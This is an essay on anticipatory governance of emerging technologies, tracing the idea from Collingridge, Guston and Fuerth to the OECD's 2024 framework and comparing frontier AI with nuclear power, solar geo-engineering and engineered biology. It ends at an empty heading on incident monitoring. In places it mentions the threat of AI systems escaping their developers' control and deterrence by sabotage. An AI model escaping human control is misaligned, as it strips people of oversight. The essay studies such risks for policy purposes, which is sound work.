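# Governing AI alongside nuclear power, geo-engineering and other high-stakes technologies: the foresight approach

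## What anticipatory governance is

Anticipatory governance is an approach to technology policy that aims to build society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while that is still possible. Social scientists developed it in the 2000s around nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Governments have since taken it up, mainly through international bodies, for synthetic biology, brain technologies and artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates of the approach cite nuclear power as a warning. *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, an essay on the approach, calls it the best chance of not entering nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) "as we blundered into the atomic age".

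### The Collingridge dilemma

Anticipatory governance responds to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, workers and customers depend on it, which makes it harder to change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

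In the 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust. By then Americans owned tens of millions of cars and had built suburbs, motorways and an oil industry around them, so nobody could have reopened the choice of how people in Los Angeles would get to work. Engines did become cleaner, but only after long fights over cost and feasibility.

Collingridge also studied how technologies become entrenched. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) uses electricity to explain what he called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. The plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, which makes the forecast appear correct. Planners never fairly compare the large power stations with energy efficiency or small local generators.

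Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out wrong, and he favoured many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several options open at once. He worried about projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite his dilemma but pass over most of this remedy. Their criticism is fair, and it applies particularly to anticipatory governance, which puts most of its effort into learning more, earlier, whereas Collingridge put much of his into reducing the cost of being wrong.

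Attempts to control technology have succeeded more often than Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, would allow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes new technologies from new harms, which Collingridge conflated. If a new kind of factory emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already know what to measure. Control is harder when the route to harm is itself new. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were in wide use before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Control is also harder when harm depends on how people use a versatile tool, or when a single name covers many different activities. The article puts both AI and climate engineering in that last group.

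### Guston's definition and its parts

The political scientist David Guston gave anticipatory governance its standard definition while running a centre for the study of nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University. A 2003 US law had required the national nanotechnology programme to study its effects on society and regularly seek public input, and the National Science Foundation gave the centre $6.2 million for its first five years. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the term as a broad capacity, extending through society and able to act on many kinds of input, to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". In line with Collingridge's dilemma, this means governing a technology before it becomes too hard to control.

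"Governance" here covers more than government. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) objected that arguments about new technology tend to be reduced to a choice between "doing" and "banning". He wanted attention on what lies between: licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, standards, codes of conduct, public protest, and the choices scientists make in the laboratory.

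Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, had earlier set out three activities that make up the capacity. The first is foresight, the structured exploration of several possible futures. At the Arizona centre, writers composed short scenes about imagined products based on the scientific literature, nanoscientists corrected the technical errors, and classes and public groups then debated the scenes. The second is engagement, a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. In spring 2008 the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum at six US sites, modelled on Danish consensus conferences, where lay people deliberated about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. The third is integration, in which social and natural scientists work together. One project trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty studies inside laboratories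 in North America, Europe and East Asia, where they raised social questions with the scientists during the research.

Barben and colleagues argued that these activities fail if different people pursue them separately, and Guston called the combination "ensemble-ization". Each activity depends on the others. Citizens cannot discuss a technology that barely exists without scenarios, scenario writers need scientists to check their work, and a social scientist in a laboratory can say little about public values if nobody has asked the public. The aim, according to the 2008 chapter quoted in Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014), is to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues" that new technologies present.

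Critics have attacked each of these relationships. They argue that nanotechnology is too vague to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that social scientists who work so closely with laboratory researchers end up sharing their overconfidence. Guston replied in 2014 that bringing in people who previously had no say may not be a complete solution, but it can push technology in a more humane direction. Genus and Stirling report a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that public engagement often stays at the margins while funders and firms make the important commitments earlier and elsewhere. Guston conceded part of this. His centre had shown that a national citizens' forum could work, but he could not say who would run one with the aim of directly influencing policy.

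### Fuerth and foresight inside government

Leon Fuerth started from that gap between foresight and decisions. He had been national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, and in 2000 the two began using the phrase "forward engagement" for an effort to deal early with threats such as pandemics, international terrorist networks and environmental breakdown. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), Fuerth recalled a White House occupied with "furious improvisation". The National Intelligence Council, a US body that produces long-range analysis, was publishing studies that sometimes drew on hundreds of scholars over several years. Fuerth saw little sign that the studies had affected how executive branch officials thought.

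Fuerth proposed a system with four components: an organised source of foresight, a network to carry its findings into policy, feedback to compare results with expectations, and an institutional culture receptive to foresight. In *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, Fuerth and Faber (2012) turned this into a menu of measures that a US president could adopt without new legislation. They knew of the nanotechnology work but used the term to mean reform of the executive branch. Guston meant a capacity of society as a whole to deal with new technology, whereas Fuerth wanted the White House to be able to deal with any problem that builds slowly. Fuerth's feedback system, which would let officials catch errors in mid-course, is also closer to Collingridge's remedy than any of the nanotechnology programme's three activities.

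### Foresight, prediction and uncertainty

Guston and Fuerth both insist that foresight differs from prediction. In a foresight exercise, planners consider how a decision made today would turn out in several plausible futures, rather than committing to one. For example, a regulator might suppose that AI systems able to run a research laboratory will arrive in two years, in ten, or never, and ask which of its plans would work in all three cases. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, explained the appeal of this approach in a 1985 passage that the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) quotes in its work on innovation. He wrote that forecasts are usually right, which makes them dangerous, because they "fail you just when you would need them most", when major shifts occur.

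One weakness of foresight is that, without probabilities, practitioners need another way to decide which scenarios deserve attention. Guston's centre used plausibility as its test, then found the concept so poorly worked out that it started a separate project on it.

This approach rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. With a risk, people can estimate the probabilities. For example, an insurer with decades of records can estimate the chance of a house fire. Under uncertainty, they have no sound basis for an estimate, because the event has never happened or the system is too new. Some people reject the distinction. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, so they will assign one to any event, though they may have little evidence for it.

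*Social Control of Technological Risks* offers a good test case in the new particle colliders at Brookhaven in New York and at CERN near Geneva. Before they opened, a few physicists took seriously the possibility that collisions between heavy nuclei could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Other experts called this remote or impossible, and there were no comparable events from which to estimate the risk. The probability may have been tiny, or nobody may have been able to know it. The experiments went ahead after expert review without disaster, which could reflect good judgement or luck.

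Some risks from AI can be estimated from past data, and others can't. A hospital can measure how often a diagnostic program misses a tumour, but nobody has a record of failures from which to calculate the chance that a much more capable future system escapes its developers' control. When the chance can't be calculated, a policy that depends on getting it right is fragile. Plans that would work in several possible futures and decisions that people can reverse are more useful.

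### Precaution, and waiting for harm

The precautionary principle is an older answer to uncertainty. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require the developer to show that a technology is safe before going ahead.

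The strong form of precaution runs into difficulty when refusing a technology also harms people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projected toll of about 4,000 early cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, on top of roughly 35 deaths soon after it. It compares these with an estimated 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations in the United States in 2010 alone. A country that rejected reactors as a precaution and burned coal instead would not have been careful. The article also credits much of nuclear power's safety record to a different form of precaution, in which engineers accepted the technology and built layers of redundant protection into its equipment, procedures and training.

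Anticipatory governance leaves open whether a society should promote a technology, restrict it or wait, and tries to ensure that somebody can choose in time. That flexibility is attractive, but it also means that a government can do all the recommended scanning and consulting and still allow every technology.

Most regulation follows harm. An industry grows, the damage becomes visible, and governments introduce rules after opponents of control have lost several rounds of argument. This has worked tolerably well for car exhaust and many other pollutants, and it avoids restricting things that turn out to be harmless. But it depends on the damage being gradual and at least partly reversible, so it is poorly suited to technologies whose first serious failure could be enormous.

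### The OECD's five elements

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, turned these ideas into general advice for governments in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which science ministers welcomed at a meeting that April. The framework describes a shift from managing the risks of technology to "getting ahead" of developments, and its aims include stimulating innovation as well as limiting harm. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies each of the framework's five elements to AI.

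| Element | What the OECD asks of governments | Main examples for AI in Perset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Begin with values that liberal democracies share, add ones specific to the technology, and apply them from the research agenda onwards | The OECD AI Principles of 2019, revised in 2024; an online catalogue of tools for applying them |
| Strategic intelligence | Scan for early signs, diagnose how far a technology needs a policy response, then assess it in depth | A monitor of AI incidents; an expert group on AI futures |
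| Stakeholder engagement | Involve the public and affected groups early, without letting vested interests dominate | Public consultations; a network of more than 400 experts |
| Agile regulation | Revise rules in cycles, allow supervised experiments, add non-binding codes | Regulatory sandboxes; technical standards; due-diligence guidance for companies |
| International co-operation | Hold forward-looking talks, agree on what counts as evidence, develop common norms | The G7 code of conduct; AI safety summits; the Council of Europe convention |

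The OECD framework keeps foresight and engagement from the Arizona nanotechnology work and also treats its elements as interdependent, but it gives more prominence to regulation and diplomacy. It starts from the values of liberal democracies, which limits international cooperation, its last element, because any worldwide arrangement for AI would have to include China.

The AI examples are uneven. The AI Incidents Monitor, an example of strategic intelligence, uses machine learning to find and classify reports of harm in the international press. Perset and colleagues admit that relying on journalists probably makes the data incomplete and possibly unrepresentative, and they describe plans to add court rulings and direct submissions. Until those sources are added, the monitor cannot record a near miss inside a company if no reporter hears about it. The expert group on AI futures, at work since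 July 2023, drew up 21 potential benefits, 38 potential risks and 66 possible policy responses, then chose priorities among them. The main risks it identified include competitive races that leave safety work underfunded, and institutions too slow to keep up. The chapter also counts expert surveys that produce timelines for AI milestones as strategic foresight, so it separates foresight from prediction less clearly in practice than in its definitions.

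Public engagement seems limited compared with the citizens' forum of 2008. Perset and colleagues list a weekly blog and a LinkedIn following of more than 30,000 as ways of informing people, but their examples of collaboration involve officials and invited experts. They mention ordinary citizens mainly in a passage on public consultation software, such as Bogotá's chatbot. On regulation, the chapter covers sandboxes (supervised trials under adjusted rules), standards, and companies' duty to look for harm in their own supply chains. None of these would by itself let a government stop a dangerous project. Perset and colleagues also acknowledge that there may not yet be agreed ways to measure qualities such as safety or explainability, which some of the standards would need.

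Perset and colleagues say they map existing initiatives, most of them the OECD's own, to illustrate how the five elements apply. They do not test whether the AI Principles changed what any company built, or whether any government acted on a warning from the monitor. The paper therefore shows that AI policy can be sorted under the five headings, but not whether this kind of steering works. Technologies with a longer history provide better evidence on that question.

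### The three technologies

Nuclear power stations split uranium atoms and turn the heat into electricity. A severe accident can spread radioactive material across borders, and the industry's enriched uranium and plutonium can also be used in weapons. States have had about seventy years to build rules and inspections for nuclear power.

Solar geo-engineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. It would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so a sudden stop could cause rapid warming. Nobody has tried it at a scale that would alter the climate. One of the main fears is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes the concern that the prospect of a cheap remedy could weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

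Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies train them on vast amounts of text and other data, using large quantities of compute (the hardware and processing needed to train and run a model). The same model can then write software, tutor a student or look for weaknesses in a bank's security. AI developers often find out what a model can do by testing it after training, whereas an engineer designs a reactor for a known output.

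## Where AI sits beside nuclear power and geo-engineering

### Which technologies appear together

Lists of technologies that need early governance vary with the concerns of the people who draw them up. The OECD chose new and fast-moving fields as examples for its 2024 framework: synthetic biology (redesigning organisms or building new ones), AI, advanced materials, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) and quantum technology (computers, sensors and networks that exploit the behaviour of matter at atomic scales). In *Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology*, an OECD presentation of an earlier draft, Winickoff (2023) defined emerging technologies as those in active development, with rapid growth and an uncertain course. His examples included immersive technologies such as the metaverse, which are missing from the 2024 examples but reappear on the OECD's current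 web page, *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. None of the three lists includes nuclear power or geo-engineering.

The OECD argues that one framework can serve such different fields because governments face the same questions in each. They must weigh benefits against risks when both are uncertain, deal with products that fall between regulators, and cooperate with countries they are also competing against. The answers will differ with a technology's maturity. The OECD notes that the risks of quantum computing are still largely speculative. Companies have begun to industrialise synthetic biology, however, and health and biosafety rules already exist, so governments may mainly need to fill gaps.

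Graabak, Koomen and Reddel chose advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate interventions and quantum technology for *Five Emerging Technologies to Act On Now*, a 2024 paper from the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They emphasise ownership, arguing that a small number of mostly commercial organisations control these fields, which leaves public officials short of the knowledge to regulate them. They also expect the five technologies to strengthen one another, with AI speeding up the other four.

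Geo-engineering does not fit that description well. Graabak and colleagues report an expert estimate that the necessary aircraft and infrastructure are more than ten years away, and they most fear a launch by a government under pressure from climate disasters. Geo-engineering seems to be included because its possible effects are large and there are no comprehensive international rules for it.

GESDA's *Responsible Anticipation*, an essay from a Geneva foundation that tracks coming scientific breakthroughs, also pairs AI with geo-engineering because both are thinly regulated. Biomedical researchers work under dense rules and a long tradition of professional ethics, while researchers in AI and geo-engineering are freer to choose their own path. The essay cites counts of 167 self-regulatory statements on AI and 18 calls for moratoria (agreed suspensions) on geo-engineering. These counts don't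 show how many researchers complied with the proposed limits.

These comparisons usually treat nuclear technology as a precedent and geo-engineering as another emerging technology. Foley, Guston and Sarewitz (2015), in *Toward the Anticipatory Governance of Geoengineering*, tested anticipatory governance on geo-engineering as "a set of emerging technologies and techniques". But the division isn't strict. Writers on global catastrophe treat nuclear weapons as a present danger, and *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* lists them among the "usual suspects" with engineered pandemics and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work). *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), on AI in nuclear facilities, allows that nuclear technology may still meet the test of "high stakes and high uncertainty" for anticipatory governance.

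The precedent is also often the bomb, and a power station has different risks and different rules.

### Baum's great downside dilemma

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute makes the most direct argument for putting geo-engineering next to AGI. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) defines a great downside dilemma as a situation in which civilisation must decide whether to take a risk that would greatly improve human life if it paid off and could end civilisation if it did not. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy, comfortable person would refuse, but someone who is broke and ill might accept. The decision therefore depends on how bad life would be without the gamble, as well as on the odds and the prize.

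Baum's nuclear precedent is Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Baum cites a Los Alamos report that described the danger as exceptionally small but further work as "highly desirable", and he infers that the risk gave the physicists some pause before they went ahead. However, his reference list dates the report to 1946, so it is weak evidence of what they thought before the test.

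Other accounts conflict on how likely the first atomic test seemed to ignite the atmosphere. Jason Matheny, when he directed CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, repeated a story that Enrico Fermi put the chance as high as 10% and that nobody showed ignition to be impossible until after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled being completely certain it would not happen. Whichever account is right, a small group settled the question in secret, and no outsider could check its answer.

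Baum's other precedent is the radio message that astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent in 1974 towards stars 25,000 light years away. They did not know whether contact with another civilisation would help or harm humanity, and the question remains unresolved.

For geo-engineering, Baum's main worry is a "double catastrophe". Aircraft would have to keep replacing the particles that reflect sunlight. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without geo-engineering, and the warming would hit people who were already struggling to recover. Farmers might not know what to plant, because the suitable crops would change too fast. Baum thinks the combination could, at worst, cause human extinction.

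How likely this is depends heavily on how long the programme lasts. Baum uses an estimate that nuclear war has a 0.1% to 1% chance of occurring in any year, and says that over hundreds or thousands of years it becomes virtually certain. If the yearly chance is p and stays constant, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 500 years that comes to about 39% on the low estimate and 99% on the high one, and over 50 years to about 5% and 39%. (Other disasters could stop the flights too, so these figures are a floor.)

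A programme that ends after some decades is therefore much less exposed than the very long one that Baum considers. Graabak and colleagues describe the shorter kind, which governments could phase out only if they reached net zero and removed huge amounts of greenhouse gas. Even then, *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* argues that governance would have to be "near perfect for multiple decades".

Baum doesn't claim to know whether to use geo-engineering. In the extreme case, unchecked warming would at times make much of the world's land too hot and humid for a human body to survive without air conditioning. But he leans towards forgoing geo-engineering and enduring ordinary warming, however painful, if civilisation could survive the worst of that warming but would collapse after a sudden halt to geo-engineering.

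Baum supposes that launching AGI would bring a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a population twice as large and living just as well. The expected population would be the same with or without AGI. If the chance of the good outcome rises to 51%, launching AGI makes the expected population 2% larger, and Baum asks whether humanity should then accept a 49% chance of extinction. Few people would, which suggests that expected population is a poor guide here. He also supposes that humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else without AGI. Launching AGI at a 50% risk of extinction then looks safer.

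That last comparison leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that other threats carry a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that 20 years of safety research would cut the risk from AGI from 50% to 10%. Humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving the wait and then a 90% chance of surviving AGI, or about 74% overall, compared with 50% if it launched AGI immediately. These numbers are invented, but when research can lower the risk, the timing of a decision matters as much as the decision. Baum said that society did not yet have to decide about either technology, and wanted research and decision-making procedures in place first.

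Baum suggests reducing the temptation by keeping humanity out of desperate circumstances, for example by cutting emissions and relieving poverty. This makes obvious sense for geo-engineering but is less convincing for AI, because companies are building advanced systems for profit and to stay ahead of rivals, and would do so even in a comfortable world. He also wrote that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no exotic materials and could run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Training the leading models now requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which are closer to an exotic material than he expected.

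By Baum's test, nuclear power barely belongs in the comparison. He lists fusion power, which would produce energy by joining atoms, among the technologies with great benefits and no civilisation-ending risk. He doesn't classify today's reactors, but even a terrible meltdown would not end civilisation. The nuclear danger on that scale comes from weapons. People who compare AI with nuclear power therefore need a different reason, usually the industry's long experience of managing severe accidents.

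### The OECD's sorting procedure, applied to AI

Baum starts with technologies he already considers dangerous, while the OECD procedure is meant to find the ones that need attention. Officials scan, diagnose and then appraise in depth. Each stage takes more resources than the last, so the diagnosis is used to filter which technologies receive an in-depth appraisal.

The OECD framework calls for diagnosing a technology along six dimensions, which Winickoff named when presenting the draft: uncertainty, risk, social licence, the pace at which the technology is emerging, strategic importance, and governance gaps. Social licence means public acceptance, which a technology can lack even when it is legal. The diagnosis helps officials decide how widely to consult.

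AI scores high for uncertainty. In 2024 Graabak and colleagues found experts divided over which new abilities would appear, how they would affect society and how hard the worst risks would be to reduce. They cite a survey of nearly 3,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for human-level performance was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey 14 months before. A forecast that changes this quickly is of limited use for planning around a date.

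AI's risk is harder to express as one score. Graabak and colleagues give examples ranging from biased hiring software to AI-designed pathogens and systems that escape human control. Officials would do better to assess frontier AI separately from narrow tools, since an average score would not describe either accurately.

The evidence on AI's social licence is mixed. Enormous numbers of people use chatbots, but using a product does not mean agreeing with the direction of its industry, and Graabak and colleagues complain that companies develop these systems without adequate public input.

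Graabak and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train a leading AI model equalled about one minute of human thought in 2010 and more than 2,000 years of it in 2024. The conversion to human thought is very rough, but it applies equally to both figures, so it does not affect the implied growth of about a billion times. In 2024 they also expected AI to become proficient in mathematics and programming "soon", and it since has. Rule-making was much slower. European Union lawmakers began work on the AI Act in 2021, and the boom in generative AI exposed the limits of the draft before they had agreed on it.

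AI is clearly of strategic importance, since the major powers are openly competing for the lead. The size of the governance gap depends on what one thinks is missing. The OECD counts AI among the fields that already have principles and developing regulation, where the work may be more about filling gaps and coordination. A much larger gap is the lack of planning for the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Graabak and colleagues agreed that the AI Act was a strong start, but found that few governments, if any, had planned for this.

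AI would advance to the detailed appraisal under almost any weighting of these results. Winickoff matched tools to what officials still need to learn: forecasting for pace, foresight for social licence and strategic importance, and early risk assessment for risks and governance gaps. He also made clear that appraisal only informs decisions. The published outline has no thresholds or weights, so a government could rate AI high on all six dimensions and still have no obligation to act.

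The same dimensions help explain why nuclear power is missing from the OECD's lists. It changes slowly, engineers understand it fairly well, and it already has dedicated regulators and treaties. Geo-engineering is also missing, even though it would score high on uncertainty, risk and governance gaps and low on public acceptance. The most likely reason is the framework's purpose. The first aim on Winickoff's list is to help bring forth transformative technologies, and few science ministries want to promote geo-engineering.

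### Four technologies compared

A regulator choosing between controls also needs to know which parts of a technology it can control. The table compares AI, nuclear power and geo-engineering with engineered biology, which often appears beside AI in lists of high-stakes technologies. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained AI model; anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

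| | AI | Nuclear power | Solar geo-engineering | Engineered biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input to control | Advanced chips | Enriched uranium and plutonium | High-altitude aircraft and the particles they release | Made-to-order DNA and the machines that synthesise it |
| Who can build it | A few companies at the frontier; many people can run a released model | States and large utilities | Probably states; a small "stunt" would be easier | Trained specialists, in growing numbers |
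| Visibility | Large data centres are visible; what runs inside them is not | High: large sites and radioactive material | High for a full programme, though its local effects are hard to prove | Low |
| Speed of change | Months | Decades | Slow: more than ten years to a working fleet, by one expert's estimate | Years |
| Reversibility | A company can withdraw a service but cannot recall released weights | Operators can close a plant; waste and contamination remain | Particles fall out within a few years, but a sudden stop brings rapid warming | Nobody can recall an organism that is spreading |
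| Reach of harm | Potentially worldwide | Regional, across borders | Worldwide and uneven | Worldwide, for a contagious pathogen |
| Do small accidents teach? | Yes for everyday failures; doubtful for loss of control | Yes, through reports of minor faults | Very little about effects on the whole climate | Partly, but a single leak could start a pandemic |

AI resembles geo-engineering in how far harm could spread, and nuclear power in its reliance on a scarce physical input. Engineered biology is the closest match for the practical problem of control. Graabak and colleagues report that reading a genome became more than 180,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, while solar cells, known for their falling price, became 23 times cheaper. AI and engineered biology also both depend on physical supplies that governments can monitor and on information that governments cannot recall once it is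 public. Suppliers with roughly 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA have committed to screening orders for dangerous sequences. But detailed instructions for building viruses exist for nearly all viral families, and new benchtop machines let laboratories make their own DNA. Chip controls would weaken in a similar way once somebody published the weights of a dangerous model.

If geo-engineering aircraft sprayed the upper atmosphere for years, everyone would notice. But if the monsoon then failed in one country, scientists could not show beyond doubt whether the spraying was to blame, as Graabak and colleagues point out. Governments would then argue over compensation without agreed facts.

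The last row of the table is the most disputable. The common contrast between nuclear engineers, who know in advance what their machines will do, and AI developers, who don't, is mostly fair for modern reactors but was not always true of bombs. In 1954, nine years after its first nuclear explosion, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

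AI developers can learn a lot from the small failures they see every day. But they may learn little about loss of control this way, because a system too weak to escape its developers' control is only limited evidence about one that could.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest study of how researchers use nuclear history to think about AI. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work on AI that draws explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. She kept 43 works that engage properly with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

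Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology go back to the years when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had yet built one. Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, with what one study calls limited or ambiguous success. In 2022, Toby Ord drew a lesson for AI from the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the US effort to build the bomb. He expects key ideas to leak even under wartime levels of security. A developer that trusted secrecy to keep its rivals far behind, and left safety research until just before it built a powerful system, would then have very little time for that research.

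A second group of researchers studies rivalry between states. Most of them reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Stafford and colleagues modelled AI competition by combining the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. Surprisingly, they found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk in their model if it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from seizing a dominant lead in AI.

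A third group of works covers international institutions and agreements, and often discusses an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material. Verification is the recurring difficulty, since inspectors can count and weigh uranium but not software. The remaining works draw lessons for domestic regulation from nuclear safety, licensing and liability, and Hatz finds them the most optimistic. As AI has advanced, researchers have tended to move from comparisons with the discoveries of the 1940s to comparisons with later treaties and regulators. Hatz warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

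Critics of the comparison object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI consists largely of software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to produce wide agreement about the danger.

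Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful, because researchers mostly use it for purposes that don't require close similarity. They take from it concepts for describing strategic competition and warnings about what failed, or would fail if someone tried it with AI. They also use it to widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered international control of atomic energy.

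Her reply works against anyone who rejects the whole comparison because AI is software. It is weaker as a general defence, because each of these uses depends on more similarity than she allows. Mutual assured destruction, for example, depended on each superpower being able to detect an attack, know who had launched it and retaliate. For the AI version to work, a state would have to know that a rival was close to a dangerous advance, and progress inside a data centre is much harder to observe than a missile launch. The name makes the arrangement sound stable whether or not these conditions hold, so someone has to check each one, which means looking for similarities.

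The failure to govern one technology is a useful warning for another only if the same cause could affect both. The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, on one reading that Hatz reports, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. If today's rivals would see an AI proposal the same way, which is quite plausible, the plan's failure is a useful warning for AI despite the technical differences. But if the plan failed mainly because of Stalin's particular aims, the lesson may not apply to AI at all. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations because history ran only once, as Hatz acknowledges.

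Using an analogy to stimulate policy imagination requires the least similarity between the technologies, but it also provides the least support for the resulting ideas. Niels Bohr was able to propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which shows that leaders will sometimes listen to a radical idea. This isn't evidence that the same idea would work for AI. The nuclear precedent can also narrow the imagination by drawing attention to superpowers, secrecy and weapons. Hatz herself notes that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles drew on product safety law and responsible innovation instead.

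Her defence is also hard to disprove, because the comparison counts as a success whether a nuclear policy suits AI and serves as a model or doesn't and serves as a warning. Her selection of studies adds to the problem. She looked for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so a writer who found nothing useful in that history would probably not be among the 43.

The analogy is more convincing when researchers compare one mechanism at a time. Sastry and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, ask whether governments could control advanced chips as they control the material for nuclear weapons. Both inputs are physical, and the supply chain for chips is concentrated, so the case for controlling a scarce input applies to chips too. They also identify two limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder to find, and anyone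 who obtains the weights of a finished model can skip the training that needed so many chips.

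## Looking ahead: scanning, forecasts and scenarios

Controls on chips, like most technology controls, take time to negotiate and enforce, so officials use foresight to decide what to prepare for. The methods range from searching websites for early warnings to writing detailed accounts of imagined futures.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The EEA's *Horizon Scanning Guide* (2021), written for European environment officials, tells scanners to frame the question first and then choose where to look, and it suggests sources such as social media, blogs, forums and art. A development that already appears in official statistics is usually too advanced to count as an early sign.

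SAEGE (2026), a project that does research for the European Commission's ethics advisers, published its first horizon scan in October 2026. Its subjects include technological sovereignty, rural spatial injustice and digitalisation, and mirror life. According to CORDIS's *Guiding EU policy through ethical insight*, an entry in the EU's database of research projects, the team planned to follow social media trends, collect text from websites automatically, map its themes and summarise the results in short briefs.

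Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, but organisms on Earth overwhelmingly use only one. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, an entry in the scan, warns that biologists may be able to build organisms from the other form within a few decades. Immune systems might not recognise them. The entry classes the issue as technological and long-term, and lists research, science and health policy as the relevant fields. It also sets out the steps towards such an organism, from mirror molecules in medicines to mirror genomes to a complete living cell. These steps are the most useful part of the entry for policymakers, who could use them to decide where the work should stop.

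Mirror life was hardly an early sign by then. In December 2024, nearly two years before, 38 scientists had published a warning about it in *Science*. Such a delay is likely when scanners search social media and websites, because they find what people are already discussing.

The EU's institutions also run a shared scan, led by the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's research service. The headline topics in ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning* for July 2022, November 2022 and June 2023 include Chinese narratives in international politics, "silent citizenship" and radical ways of producing food. None of the headline topics in these issues is about AI, although OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. "AI-generated worlds" joined the list in November 2023. Scanners could fairly say that everyone was already watching AI by June 2023 and that their job is to find what others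 miss, but this doesn't justify leaving AI out in July 2022.

Consulting more people doesn't necessarily produce a more useful scan. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists, who looked 12 months and five years ahead. Its main findings were that AI is turning from a set of separate tools into infrastructure, and that gaps in governance are the dominant source of risk. Few people would disagree, but an official could do little with either finding. The 33 participants in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* considered only the military use of AI to augment human performance. Their 12 issues included whether an enemy could hack a neural device connected to AI, which a defence ministry could start investigating straight away. But participants who are asked such a narrow question won't notice anything outside it.

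### Monitoring incidents

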